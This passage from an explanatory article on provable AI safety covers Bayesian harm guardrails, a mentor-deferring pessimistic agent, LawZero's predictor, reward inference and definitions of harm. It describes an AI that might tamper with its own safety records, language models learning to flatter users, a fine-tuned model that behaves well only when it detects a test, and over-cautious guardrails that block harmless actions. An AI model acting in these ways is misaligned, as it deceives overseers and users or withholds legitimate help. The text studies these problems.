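If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise the episode lasted up to 25 steps. The researchers set the threshold at the best action's expected average reward, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. This imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. An action whose average reward was exactly at the threshold would cause an explosion half the time.

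Each guardrail estimated the chance that an action would cause an explosion, using a different method, and rejected the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. If a guardrail rejected every action, the episode ended. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and tried several limits.

| Guardrail | Source of the harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
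| Average | All theories, weighted by posterior | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Independent-data rule | The theory with the largest posterior × harm | Very cautious, although its assumptions did not hold here |
| Dependent-data rule | The most alarming theory in the set | From reckless to extremely cautious, depending on α |

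Even perfect knowledge didn't help when the limit on risk was 10% per step, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion.

With α close to 1, the dependent-data rule considered hardly any theory except the most probable one and rarely rejected anything. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with both more explosions and less reward.

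The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. Each theory's prior was 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and the guarantee is vacuous from about 0.001 upwards. In a separate test without a guardrail, the set's highest estimate exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed for larger values of α. However, this came mostly from the safer actions, and for actions with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. In this experiment, a designer could therefore have the proved bound or a useful agent, but not clearly both, even though there were only 1,024 theories and one of them was guaranteed to be true.

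### Doubt about what counts as harm

The same posterior can include uncertainty about what a specification means. Suppose doctors instruct a system not to harm patients, and it is unclear whether a week of severe nausea from a drug counts as harm. Each theory can combine an explanation of how the drug works with a definition of "harm". If definitions that include nausea have 20% of the posterior weight and the drug causes nausea in 30% of patients, the average chance of harm from nausea is 6%. If a guardrail uses the most alarming plausible theory instead of the average, the chance is 30%.

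Both readings predict the same symptoms, so more patient data won't show which is right. The ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. This helps safety because the system can't become confident in the convenient reading just by observing more patients.

Bengio and colleagues apply this to a system that might tamper with its own safety records. Under one theory, harm is whatever injures people, and under another, it is whatever the sensors record as harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, and if α is small enough the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering with the sensors also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the records would start to count as evidence for the wrong theory.

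This works only if the intended reading is on the list with a reasonable weight, and people often can't say precisely what they intend. Bengio and colleagues also require some process that produces information about harm, though developers don't have to write down a safety constraint. They leave the construction of that process to future work.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

An earlier proposal, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), requires no description of harm. It defines an agent that ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of the total posterior probability, such as 95%. The agent then applies the maximin rule to those models, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

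A pessimistic agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that people already trust. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if every policy open to the agent has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

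Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They give no figures for how long this takes. They explain that the usual kind of bound on losses is impossible in general because some environments contain traps that an agent can never leave.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Take any event *E*, such as the release of a toxin, that is simple enough to compute. Alongside the true model there is an alarming twin, which makes the same predictions until *E* first happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until *E* happens, no data can separate the two, so the twin's weight remains a constant fraction *c* of the true model's. The true model's weight has a floor, by the same argument about 1/*p*, so the twin's weight has one too. If β is close enough to 1, the set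 includes the twin, and any policy that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers. With *w* as the true model's prior, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

For example, if *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, the agent needs a β of 99.995% for this probability to be 95%.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to describe *E*, or even to be able to recognise it. But it applies equally to good events, so a very pessimistic agent will leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor, just as it will the first disaster, because both are unprecedented.

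The theorem also covers only the action that directly causes the event. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Let *E* be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. *E* would probably never happen with a mentor alone, but it is certain to happen with the agent, however pessimistic the agent is. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the mentor can take the last step. An agent could therefore, over many steps, create a situation in which a trusted mentor's next action accidentally causes the event.

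### LawZero's predictor

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system designed to predict the world without having goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety argument for Scientist AI's central component.

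The predictor is a neural network that takes a true-or-false statement and some context, and returns a probability. Developers would train it to approximate the posterior given a fixed set of data. Measurements and proved theorems go into the data as facts, while most text goes in as a record that somebody wrote it. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", but would not include the statement itself as a fact. The predictor then has to infer whether the statement is true.

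"Disinterested" means that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. If developers rewarded a forecaster of bank failures whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to predict failures that its own announcements would cause. Developers can still ask a disinterested predictor what an announcement would do, but the answer doesn't feed back into that round of training.

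The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if an answer is released with the odds if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds by a set threshold or more. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer may multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.65, so the probability of harm could rise from 0.1% to 0.16%, or from 20% to 29%.

Unlike the 2024 rule, this guardrail uses the average chance of harm across theories. Suppose a theory with 1% of the weight predicts a 90% chance of harm if the system releases an answer. If the other theories average 0.1%, including this theory raises the overall average to about 1%, the odds increase tenfold, and the guardrail withholds the answer. But if the other theories average 10%, the overall average rises only to 10.8%, and the guardrail releases the answer. The 2024 rule would use the 90% figure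 in both cases. To reduce the danger of misreading a specification, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor not to confidently exclude the intended meaning. A reading under which the answer is harmful then raises the predicted chance of harm, but only in proportion to its weight.

A second threshold limits the total increase in the log-odds of harm over the deployment, because small risks can accumulate. If 100 answers each multiplied the odds of harm by 1.1 and the effects compounded, the odds would increase almost 14,000-fold. A predictor is *dangerous* if the system exceeds this threshold even with the guardrail in place.

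The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every stage of training

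probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is a simple sum over the bands. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge perhaps 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any one of these mistakes and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration probably greatly understates the danger,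 because one false belief could lead a predictor to make all 10,000 mistakes. For example, it might believe that encouraging lonely people to avoid their friends is harmless. If 1% of predictors had that belief, *R* might be close to 1%.

The argument for a small *C* is that training does not reward harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a predictor dangerous also makes it easier for training to find. An appendix divides the bound into four parts: how rare dangerous predictors are in a band, how many patterns of error could cause the harm, how uneven the random starting weights are, and how much information training can accidentally provide about where the dangerous predictors lie. In a network that answers a vast number of possible queries, the first part could outweigh the other three, but this advantage can disappear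 if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. Researchers can search each band for dangerous predictors, and finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though finding none would not prove it.

A simpler result needs neither *C* nor *R*. With unlimited computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses it. The result also assumes that the total risk of the exact-posterior system is below the second threshold.

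Bengio and colleagues are frank about what their argument leaves open:

- It measures harm according to the posterior, not the real world. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the theorem gives no protection against it.
- It concerns hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people who misuse accurate predictions.
- It assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm.
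- It doesn't show that an agent built around the predictor would be safe, or that several predictors would be safe together.
- It treats withholding an answer as the cautious option. In an emergency ward, silence can also kill.

The paper also says what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it. So it gives reasons to think that a predictor of this kind would not develop harmful goals, but no numerical limit on the risk of a particular drug or policy.

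### When the true theory is not on the list

All three proposals assume realizability, and in a stronger form than infra-Bayesianism does, because each theory has to give exact probabilities.

Without realizability, a learner can become almost certain of a false theory, as with the machine's failure rate. Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that it may also never settle on one theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads, an ordinary result, the learner is almost certain of the 60% theory. A later run of tails can make it just as certain of the 40% theory, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

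Errors that all the theories share are worse for bounding harm. Suppose every theory on the list says that a drug's risk doesn't depend on the dose, but the drug actually harms 1% of patients at a low dose and 10% at a high one. If 10,000 patients have taken the low dose and 100 were harmed, every theory that still fits the data puts the risk near 1% for both doses. A guardrail with a 2% limit will then allow the high dose, even if it uses the most alarming plausible theory. By the time the estimate is high enough to block the high dose, dozens more people will have been harmed, and the guardrail will also block the low dose, even though its true risk is below the limit.

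*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose theories are all wrong and whose actions determine what data they see. Such an agent settles on whichever theories fit its data best, then chooses the best action according to those theories, which produces more data. An action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if the data it generates support a theory under which that action is best. Suppose the agent gives only the high dose, which works better when it does no harm. It correctly learns that 10% of patients come to harm, but it assumes that the low dose is just as risky, so it has no reason to switch. Raising the penalty for harm doesn't help, because in the agent's view this makes both doses worse by the same amount.

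Some agents never settle on one action, so Xu and colleagues also use a broader concept, *Berk-Nash rationalizability*. The procedure starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that could not be best under any belief the agent might learn from the actions still in the set, until no more can be removed. The economists Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under certain conditions, any action the agent keeps returning to is among those that remain. If all the remaining actions are safe, so is the agent's long-run behaviour, though the agent may do harm earlier.

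Xu and colleagues use this to explain why language models flatter users. A model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy will learn from users' approval that agreeing with them is correct. They tested six families of language models and report that safe behaviour occurred only within narrow ranges of rewards, as their theory predicts. They conclude that developers should work on what a system can believe, as well as what they reward. The experiments are consistent with that view but don't show that the models contain anything like a list of theories.

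They also call their definition of safety "considerably more concrete" than the one in guaranteed safe AI. But working out which actions survive requires knowing how the real environment responds to each action. That knowledge is a world model, which people lack in medicine or economics.

### The price of a longer list

The obvious remedy is to include more theories. LawZero's researchers would allow any causal model that people can express in language, mathematics or computer code, and would give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. Cohen and Hutter suggest a similarly broad class. The list is then much more likely to contain the true theory, but that theory's prior probability becomes tiny.

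| Prior of the true theory | Floor for a 95% guarantee | Most theories that can be above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000005% | 20 million |

If each bit of description halves a theory's prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. To include such a theory, the guardrail would have to consider practically every theory that the data had not ruled out.

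Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the true theory's weight before the agent takes over, and the posterior at that point would serve as the new prior. This probably helps a great deal, but the designers still have to choose β or α, and the right choice depends on the true theory's weight. They can't look up that weight because they don't know which theory is true. In the bandit experiment, they knew the weight because all 1,024 theories had the same prior by design.

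Computing the posterior can also be infeasible. With 300 features instead of ten, the bandit would have 2³⁰⁰ theories, too many for any computer to list. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed training neural networks to estimate posteriors and search for cautious theories, but noted that approximating the set of such theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. The theorems assume exact posteriors, so proving a bound on harm would also require proving a limit on the network's error. The paper lists this as an open problem, along with the danger that an agent learns to exploit the network's errors.

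### Evidence about untried actions

If a guardrail's list of theories is long enough, it will also include alarming twins of the true theory, like the one in Cohen and Hutter's proof. Suppose the true theory has 50% of the posterior and a twin has 1%. The twin agrees with the true theory about everything so far but predicts a 90% chance of harm from an action that nobody has tried. Data about other actions can eliminate the remaining theories but can't distinguish between these two, so the true theory's share rises to 98% and the twin's rises to 2%. With a floor of 0.5%, the guardrail rejects the action forever, even if it is harmless.

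Without informative data, the 2024 bound still holds, but it is too high to be useful. This is safer than a false bound, but it is still a problem if it could block a new treatment. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems and suggest a mentor as a possible solution. If the mentor takes the action and nothing goes wrong, the twin loses most of its weight.

Designers could also give the twins less weight from the start. LawZero's researchers require that the same mechanisms produce past and future events, which excludes a theory that the laws of nature will change at some future date. This requirement doesn't exclude the theory that a certain molecule has always been poisonous but nobody has swallowed it yet. Only evidence about the molecule, such as tests on cells or a very small dose given to a volunteer, can exclude that theory.

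## Why human preferences and harm resist precise specification

Suppose the volunteer's small dose does no damage, larger trials follow, and pharmacologists eventually have a perfect model of the drug. It predicts that among every 1,000 patients, the drug will save the lives of 20, make 300 sick for a week, and kill one who would otherwise have lived. Even with these figures, whether doctors may prescribe the drug depends on which outcomes people find acceptable, and that judgment has to be put in mathematical form before a verifier can use it.

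Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. A perfect world model would predict what happens to each person who follows the advice, but people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether someone was harmed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, and "harmful" would still need a definition.

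### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, like world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition and preference |
| 2 | Written in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Written by hand in a formal language, for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
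| 4 | Written in logic at the top level, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts |
| 5 | Composed by AI from parts that people have audited in full |
| 6 | Written by hand for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

Today's chatbots are at levels 1 and 2, since their developers train them on people's ratings of answers and on written principles that another model applies. Control engineers routinely work at level 3, which includes the requirement that "*d* never falls below zero" for the vehicle on the track. At level 4, an engineer might write "never hit a pedestrian" and use a network to determine what counts as a pedestrian. If the network doesn't recognise someone in a wheelchair, the vehicle could hit them without violating the theorem. Nobody has achieved anything like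 level 7.

Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. Nobody can define a correct pedestrian detector, but "the car does not collide with anything" is easier to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, as it could with "keep the chance of a collision below one in a million". "Make the passengers as happy as possible" fails this requirement because there is always more happiness to gain, so the system can never stop.

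### Inferring wants from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer what people want from their behaviour, which may help when they can't write it down. It represents wants as a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), a number for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′, and searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes the reward at each step count a little less than at the step before.

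Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

This is called *potential shaping*. Along a path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

because everything after the starting state cancels. Every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan is still the best and the whole ranking of plans is unchanged.

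Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose an operation succeeds 90% of the time. A patient who values success at 10 and failure at 0 expects an average value of 9, as does a patient who values both results at 9, so the two make the same choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that two rewards rank all plans alike exactly when they differ by some combination of these three changes.

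The ambiguity is harmless while conditions stay the same. But if the patients move to a hospital where the operation succeeds only half the time, one will expect 5 from it and the other will still expect 9. An observer could not have worked out from their earlier choices which patient was which.

How much ambiguity remains also depends on how we assume people choose. If a doctor always prescribes drug A and the algorithm assumes perfect choices, it learns nothing about whether B is better than C, which matters once A runs out. A common alternative is the *Boltzmann* model, in which people choose an action with probability proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably they choose. If the doctor occasionally prescribes B and C, the algorithm can then infer which is better, and only the harmless ambiguities remain. Observing people in several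 environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a result that if these environments differ enough, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even though it is still not unique.

### The sign of the reward

All of this assumes that people try, however imperfectly, to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Now let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

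(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* do the same thing in every situation. Similarly, a brilliant chess player who wants to win makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but is perfectly bad at losing. Watching them play more games, or a different game, would not reveal which player wants to win.

Simplicity does not rule out the second explanation, which needs only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that each action is its own reward. An explanation that most of us would accept, with a realistic account of human biases, takes longer to write down. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half as large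 as the worst possible loss.

In practice, people constantly infer what others want, and they mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions which the behaviour itself doesn't contain. An engineer can easily supply some of these. For example, assuming that people are not usually trying to fail rules out the conclusion that a chess player who loses wanted to lose. Other assumptions are contentious. If a smoker buys cigarettes every day and says every day that she wants to stop, she may want the cigarettes and not mean what she says, or she may want to stop and keep failing. Somebody has to decide which interpretation to use, and a verifier can't check that decision against her behaviour, which fits both.

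| Two rewards that explain the same behaviour | When the difference matters |
|---|---|
| One is a positive multiple of the other | When someone adds up the rewards of several people |
| They differ by potential shaping | When the discount factor changes |
| They have the same average over an action's results | When the odds of those results change |
| They share a best plan but rank the rest differently | When the best plan is unavailable |
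| One is the negative of the other | Always |

### Small errors in the model of choice

Standard algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have good evidence against both assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no model of human choice will ever be free of errors, so the question is how much harm a small error does.

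Work on the sensitivity of reward inference shows that even a small error in an assumption can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. On the scale used to compare two rewards, 0 means that they rank all plans alike and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one.

Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the algorithm assumes that a patient's daily discount factor is 0.99 when it is really 0.98. Let Φ be 1,000 on days in hospital and 0 on other days. With a factor of 0.99, the shaping terms cancel, so the algorithm can include them in the reward it infers without worsening the fit. If an AI system then plans for the patient with the correct factor, the terms no longer cancel, and each later day in hospital adds (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 to the reward. If ordinary pleasures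 are worth about 1 a day, the system will keep the patient in hospital. An error in the assumed odds of an action's results can do similar damage.

Small errors in the observed behaviour matter as well. In the Boltzmann model, someone who picks treatment A over treatment B 50.1% of the time prefers A, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time prefers B. That might seem unimportant, since a person so close to indifference has little to lose. But the same figures fit a person who cares enormously and understands the choice very poorly, and behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two it is. (An error in β itself does no harm to the ranking, because it only rescales the reward.)

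These are worst cases over all conceivable rewards. The hospital example needs a Φ a thousand times larger than anything else the patient cares about. A designer could exclude such rewards, provided the true one is not among them. The experimental evidence is also milder. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of choice led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, while the assumption of perfect choice tolerates none. So the method may be good enough for recommending films, but a formal guarantee has to cover the worst case or rest on a proof that it can't arise.

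A good fit to the data also doesn't show that a model of someone's preferences is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that one of the standard models can explain any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability, whether or not the person actually chooses the way the model assumes.

### Goodhart's law

People who can't specify what they want often specify something close to it that they can measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this law.

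In one model, the world has several attributes that people care about, and more of each is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designer gives a machine a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

Their example is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People's total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

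| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system increases total utility, because revenue and engagement were too low, so anyone testing it early would have found that it worked. From midway on, the proxy keeps rising while total utility falls, eventually below its starting level.

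The loss here is modest. The theorem needs two conditions for the loss to be unlimited. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall very low. For example, suppose revenue *r* and well-being *w* share a budget, *r* + *w* ≤ 10, and the harm from a shortage of either doubles with each unit lost, so that the total harm is 2^(−*r*) + 2^(−*w*). When *r* and *w* are both 5, the harm is about 0.06. When *r* is 20 and *w* is −10, it is 1,024, and a machine that maximises revenue will go further still. If people instead valued the simple sum *r* + *w*, the first condition would fail, and the machine could trade well-being for revenue forever without making them worse off by their own standard. But most things people care about are more like the case with doubling harm, in that people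 will give up some sleep for money but not all of it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find two ways to use an incomplete proxy safely. If the machine holds every attribute the proxy omits constant, a suitable proxy is safe to maximise. If people can replace the proxy often enough, always choosing the attributes that matter most at the moment, each short period brings an improvement, provided the machine changes the world slowly and never wastes resources. If the machine might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off at once.

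A specification that sets a limit, such as a maximum chance of collision, creates less pressure towards extreme behaviour than one that sets a quantity to maximise. The problem remains, because most useful systems maximise something else subject to the limit, and they can sacrifice whatever the limit leaves out.

Recent experiments with simulated robots show the same pattern. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had the robots plan by searching for actions that scored well on a reward model trained on human preferences. Searching harder cut true performance by up to 76%, even though the reward model still predicted 75–97% of human judgements it had not seen. In a drawer-opening task with human labels, a policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in all ten runs, but a planner that started from this policy and searched for something better failed in all 20. The safest remedy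 they tested limits the search according to how much the reward model's errors vary among the candidate actions. On the drawer task and one other, it kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's performance, which is still slightly worse than not searching at all.

### What counts as harm

A designer might hope to avoid specifying preferences by requiring only that the system not harm anyone. Under the obvious definition of harm, which is counterfactual, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it.

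Philosophers have counterexamples to the obvious definition of harm, which is that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this definition the heart attack did not harm him. In another, Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the same definition Batman has harmed him.

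Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition that handles both. It uses a causal model, written as a set of equations, along with a utility for each outcome and a *default* utility that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if

- the outcome is worse for them than the default, and
- taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

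To test for causation, we change the action and may hold some other facts as they actually were. Batman was already dead from the heart attack, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his outcome is not below the default and Batman did not harm him by not giving him any. If Batman had given him a set every year, the default would include the clubs, and not giving them would count as harm.

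A case with a self-driving car is more troublesome. The car suddenly detects a stationary vehicle ahead, with eight seconds to impact. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car swerves into a safety fence and injures him. The injury has a utility of 0.5, hitting the vehicle has a utility of 0, and no injury has a utility of 1, which is also the default. The swerve harms Bob under the definition because, if we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle and remove the swerve, he is unhurt. But Beckers and colleagues call a harm *strict* only if the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. This harm is not strict, because without the swerve the car would have hit the vehicle.

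Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he would have steered round the obstacle. If the model includes "alert the driver" as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve becomes a strict harm. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the definition shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about. That may be true in court, but a verifier needs the list of options and the default before the car leaves the factory, and the manufacturer has an incentive to keep the list short.

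Experts also dispute the definition. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson object that it allows so much freedom in what to hold fixed that it labels some harmless actions as harmful. They compare each action with a default action instead. Beckers and colleagues answer that, under this approach, a doctor who follows the guidelines would never harm anyone, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the medicine.

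Another difficulty is that comparisons of harm can be circular when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. This can happen if we measure a treatment's harm by counting the patients who would have done better on the other treatment. Suppose, for example, that there are three equally common types of patient.

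| Type of patient | Best treatment | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |

If two thirds of patients do better on treatment B than on A, two thirds do better on C than on B, and two thirds do better on A than on C, then a system that had to avoid the more harmful of any two treatments could not prescribe any of the three. Sawant and Stensrud would rank treatments by expected utility, which always gives a consistent order. But a benefit to one patient can then make up for an injury to another, and many people want a rule against harm to prevent exactly that.

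### Effects on other people's systems

Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary, well-formed requests to someone else's database server, and the series triggers a bug that nobody knows about and destroys the data. How could the program's developers have specified that this must not happen?

Developers can prove a lot about the program itself, such as that it never sends a malformed request and that no attacker can take it over. To prove that it causes no damage elsewhere, a verifier would also need the code of every system the program might touch, including the bugs. Even then, the developers would still have to say which changes count as damage. Each request changes the server that receives it a little, if only by adding a line to its log. A rule against all changes would make the program useless, and a list of forbidden changes would cover only the ones somebody thought of.

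It may be better to verify the server. If its owners prove that no series of requests can destroy the data, it no longer matters what the other program is meant to do. This approach makes sense for software, which people can rewrite if they don't trust it, but it doesn't carry over to patients, because nobody can redesign them.

### Whose preferences

The preferences discussed so far belong to one person or to a group that agrees. But Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Ammann lists how to do this among the open problems of the Safeguarded AI programme, including how to combine people's attitudes to risk when information about them is partial or uncertain.

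A certificate has only one threshold. Suppose half a town would accept a yearly chance of a serious accident of one in a thousand, and the other half would accept one in a million. If the stricter view always prevails, any single resident can veto the project. The ordinary average of the two limits is about one in 2,000, which is about 500 times the risk the cautious half would accept. The geometric average is about one in 32,000. The mathematics doesn't make either average fairer. Voting doesn't always settle the question either. If the three types of patient in the table were three voters, a majority would prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

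Ammann is interested in bargaining solutions. The best known, due to John Nash, chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, each measured against having no agreement. Suppose a full release of some technology would bring patients a gain of 10 and neighbours of the plant a gain of 1, while a cautious release would bring them 4 and 3. Adding the gains would favour the full release, 11 to 7, but Nash's method favours the cautious one, 12 to 10.

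The scale of a person's reward was a harmless ambiguity before, but now it matters. Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale, so one could just as well multiply all the neighbours' figures by five. The sums then become 15 for the full release and 19 for the cautious one, which reverses the decision. The products become 50 and 60, so their order stays the same. This is an advantage of Nash's rule, but the parties must first agree on what happens if they can't reach a deal, and that is as contentious as the default in the definition of harm. For example, a town where the plant already operates has a different starting point from one where somebody wants to build it.

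### Two recent limit results

Some researchers have tried to prove that these difficulties are unavoidable. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what behavioural tests can reveal about the norms an AI system follows. In one illustration, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. An agent would pass every test if it took the safe path when it detected guardrails and a risky shortcut when it didn't. Santos-Grueiro also built a working example by ordinary fine-tuning of a small language model. The model complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and less reliably when the signal was only implicit.

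The theorem assumes that tests cover finitely many situations, that the agent can respond to clues that it is being tested, and that two possible sets of norms lead to the same behaviour in all the tested situations but not elsewhere. It follows that the tests can't distinguish the two sets. This is correct, but the last assumption nearly contains the conclusion, and the same could be shown of a sorting program tested on a thousand lists. Santos-Grueiro doesn't present the theorem as a universal impossibility, and it doesn't apply to proofs that cover every input or to evidence from inside the system.

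A further result in the same work is more useful. Let *V* be the largest difference between how likely any behaviour is in tests and how likely it is in use, and let *L* be the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in. Then

*V* ≤ √(2*L*)

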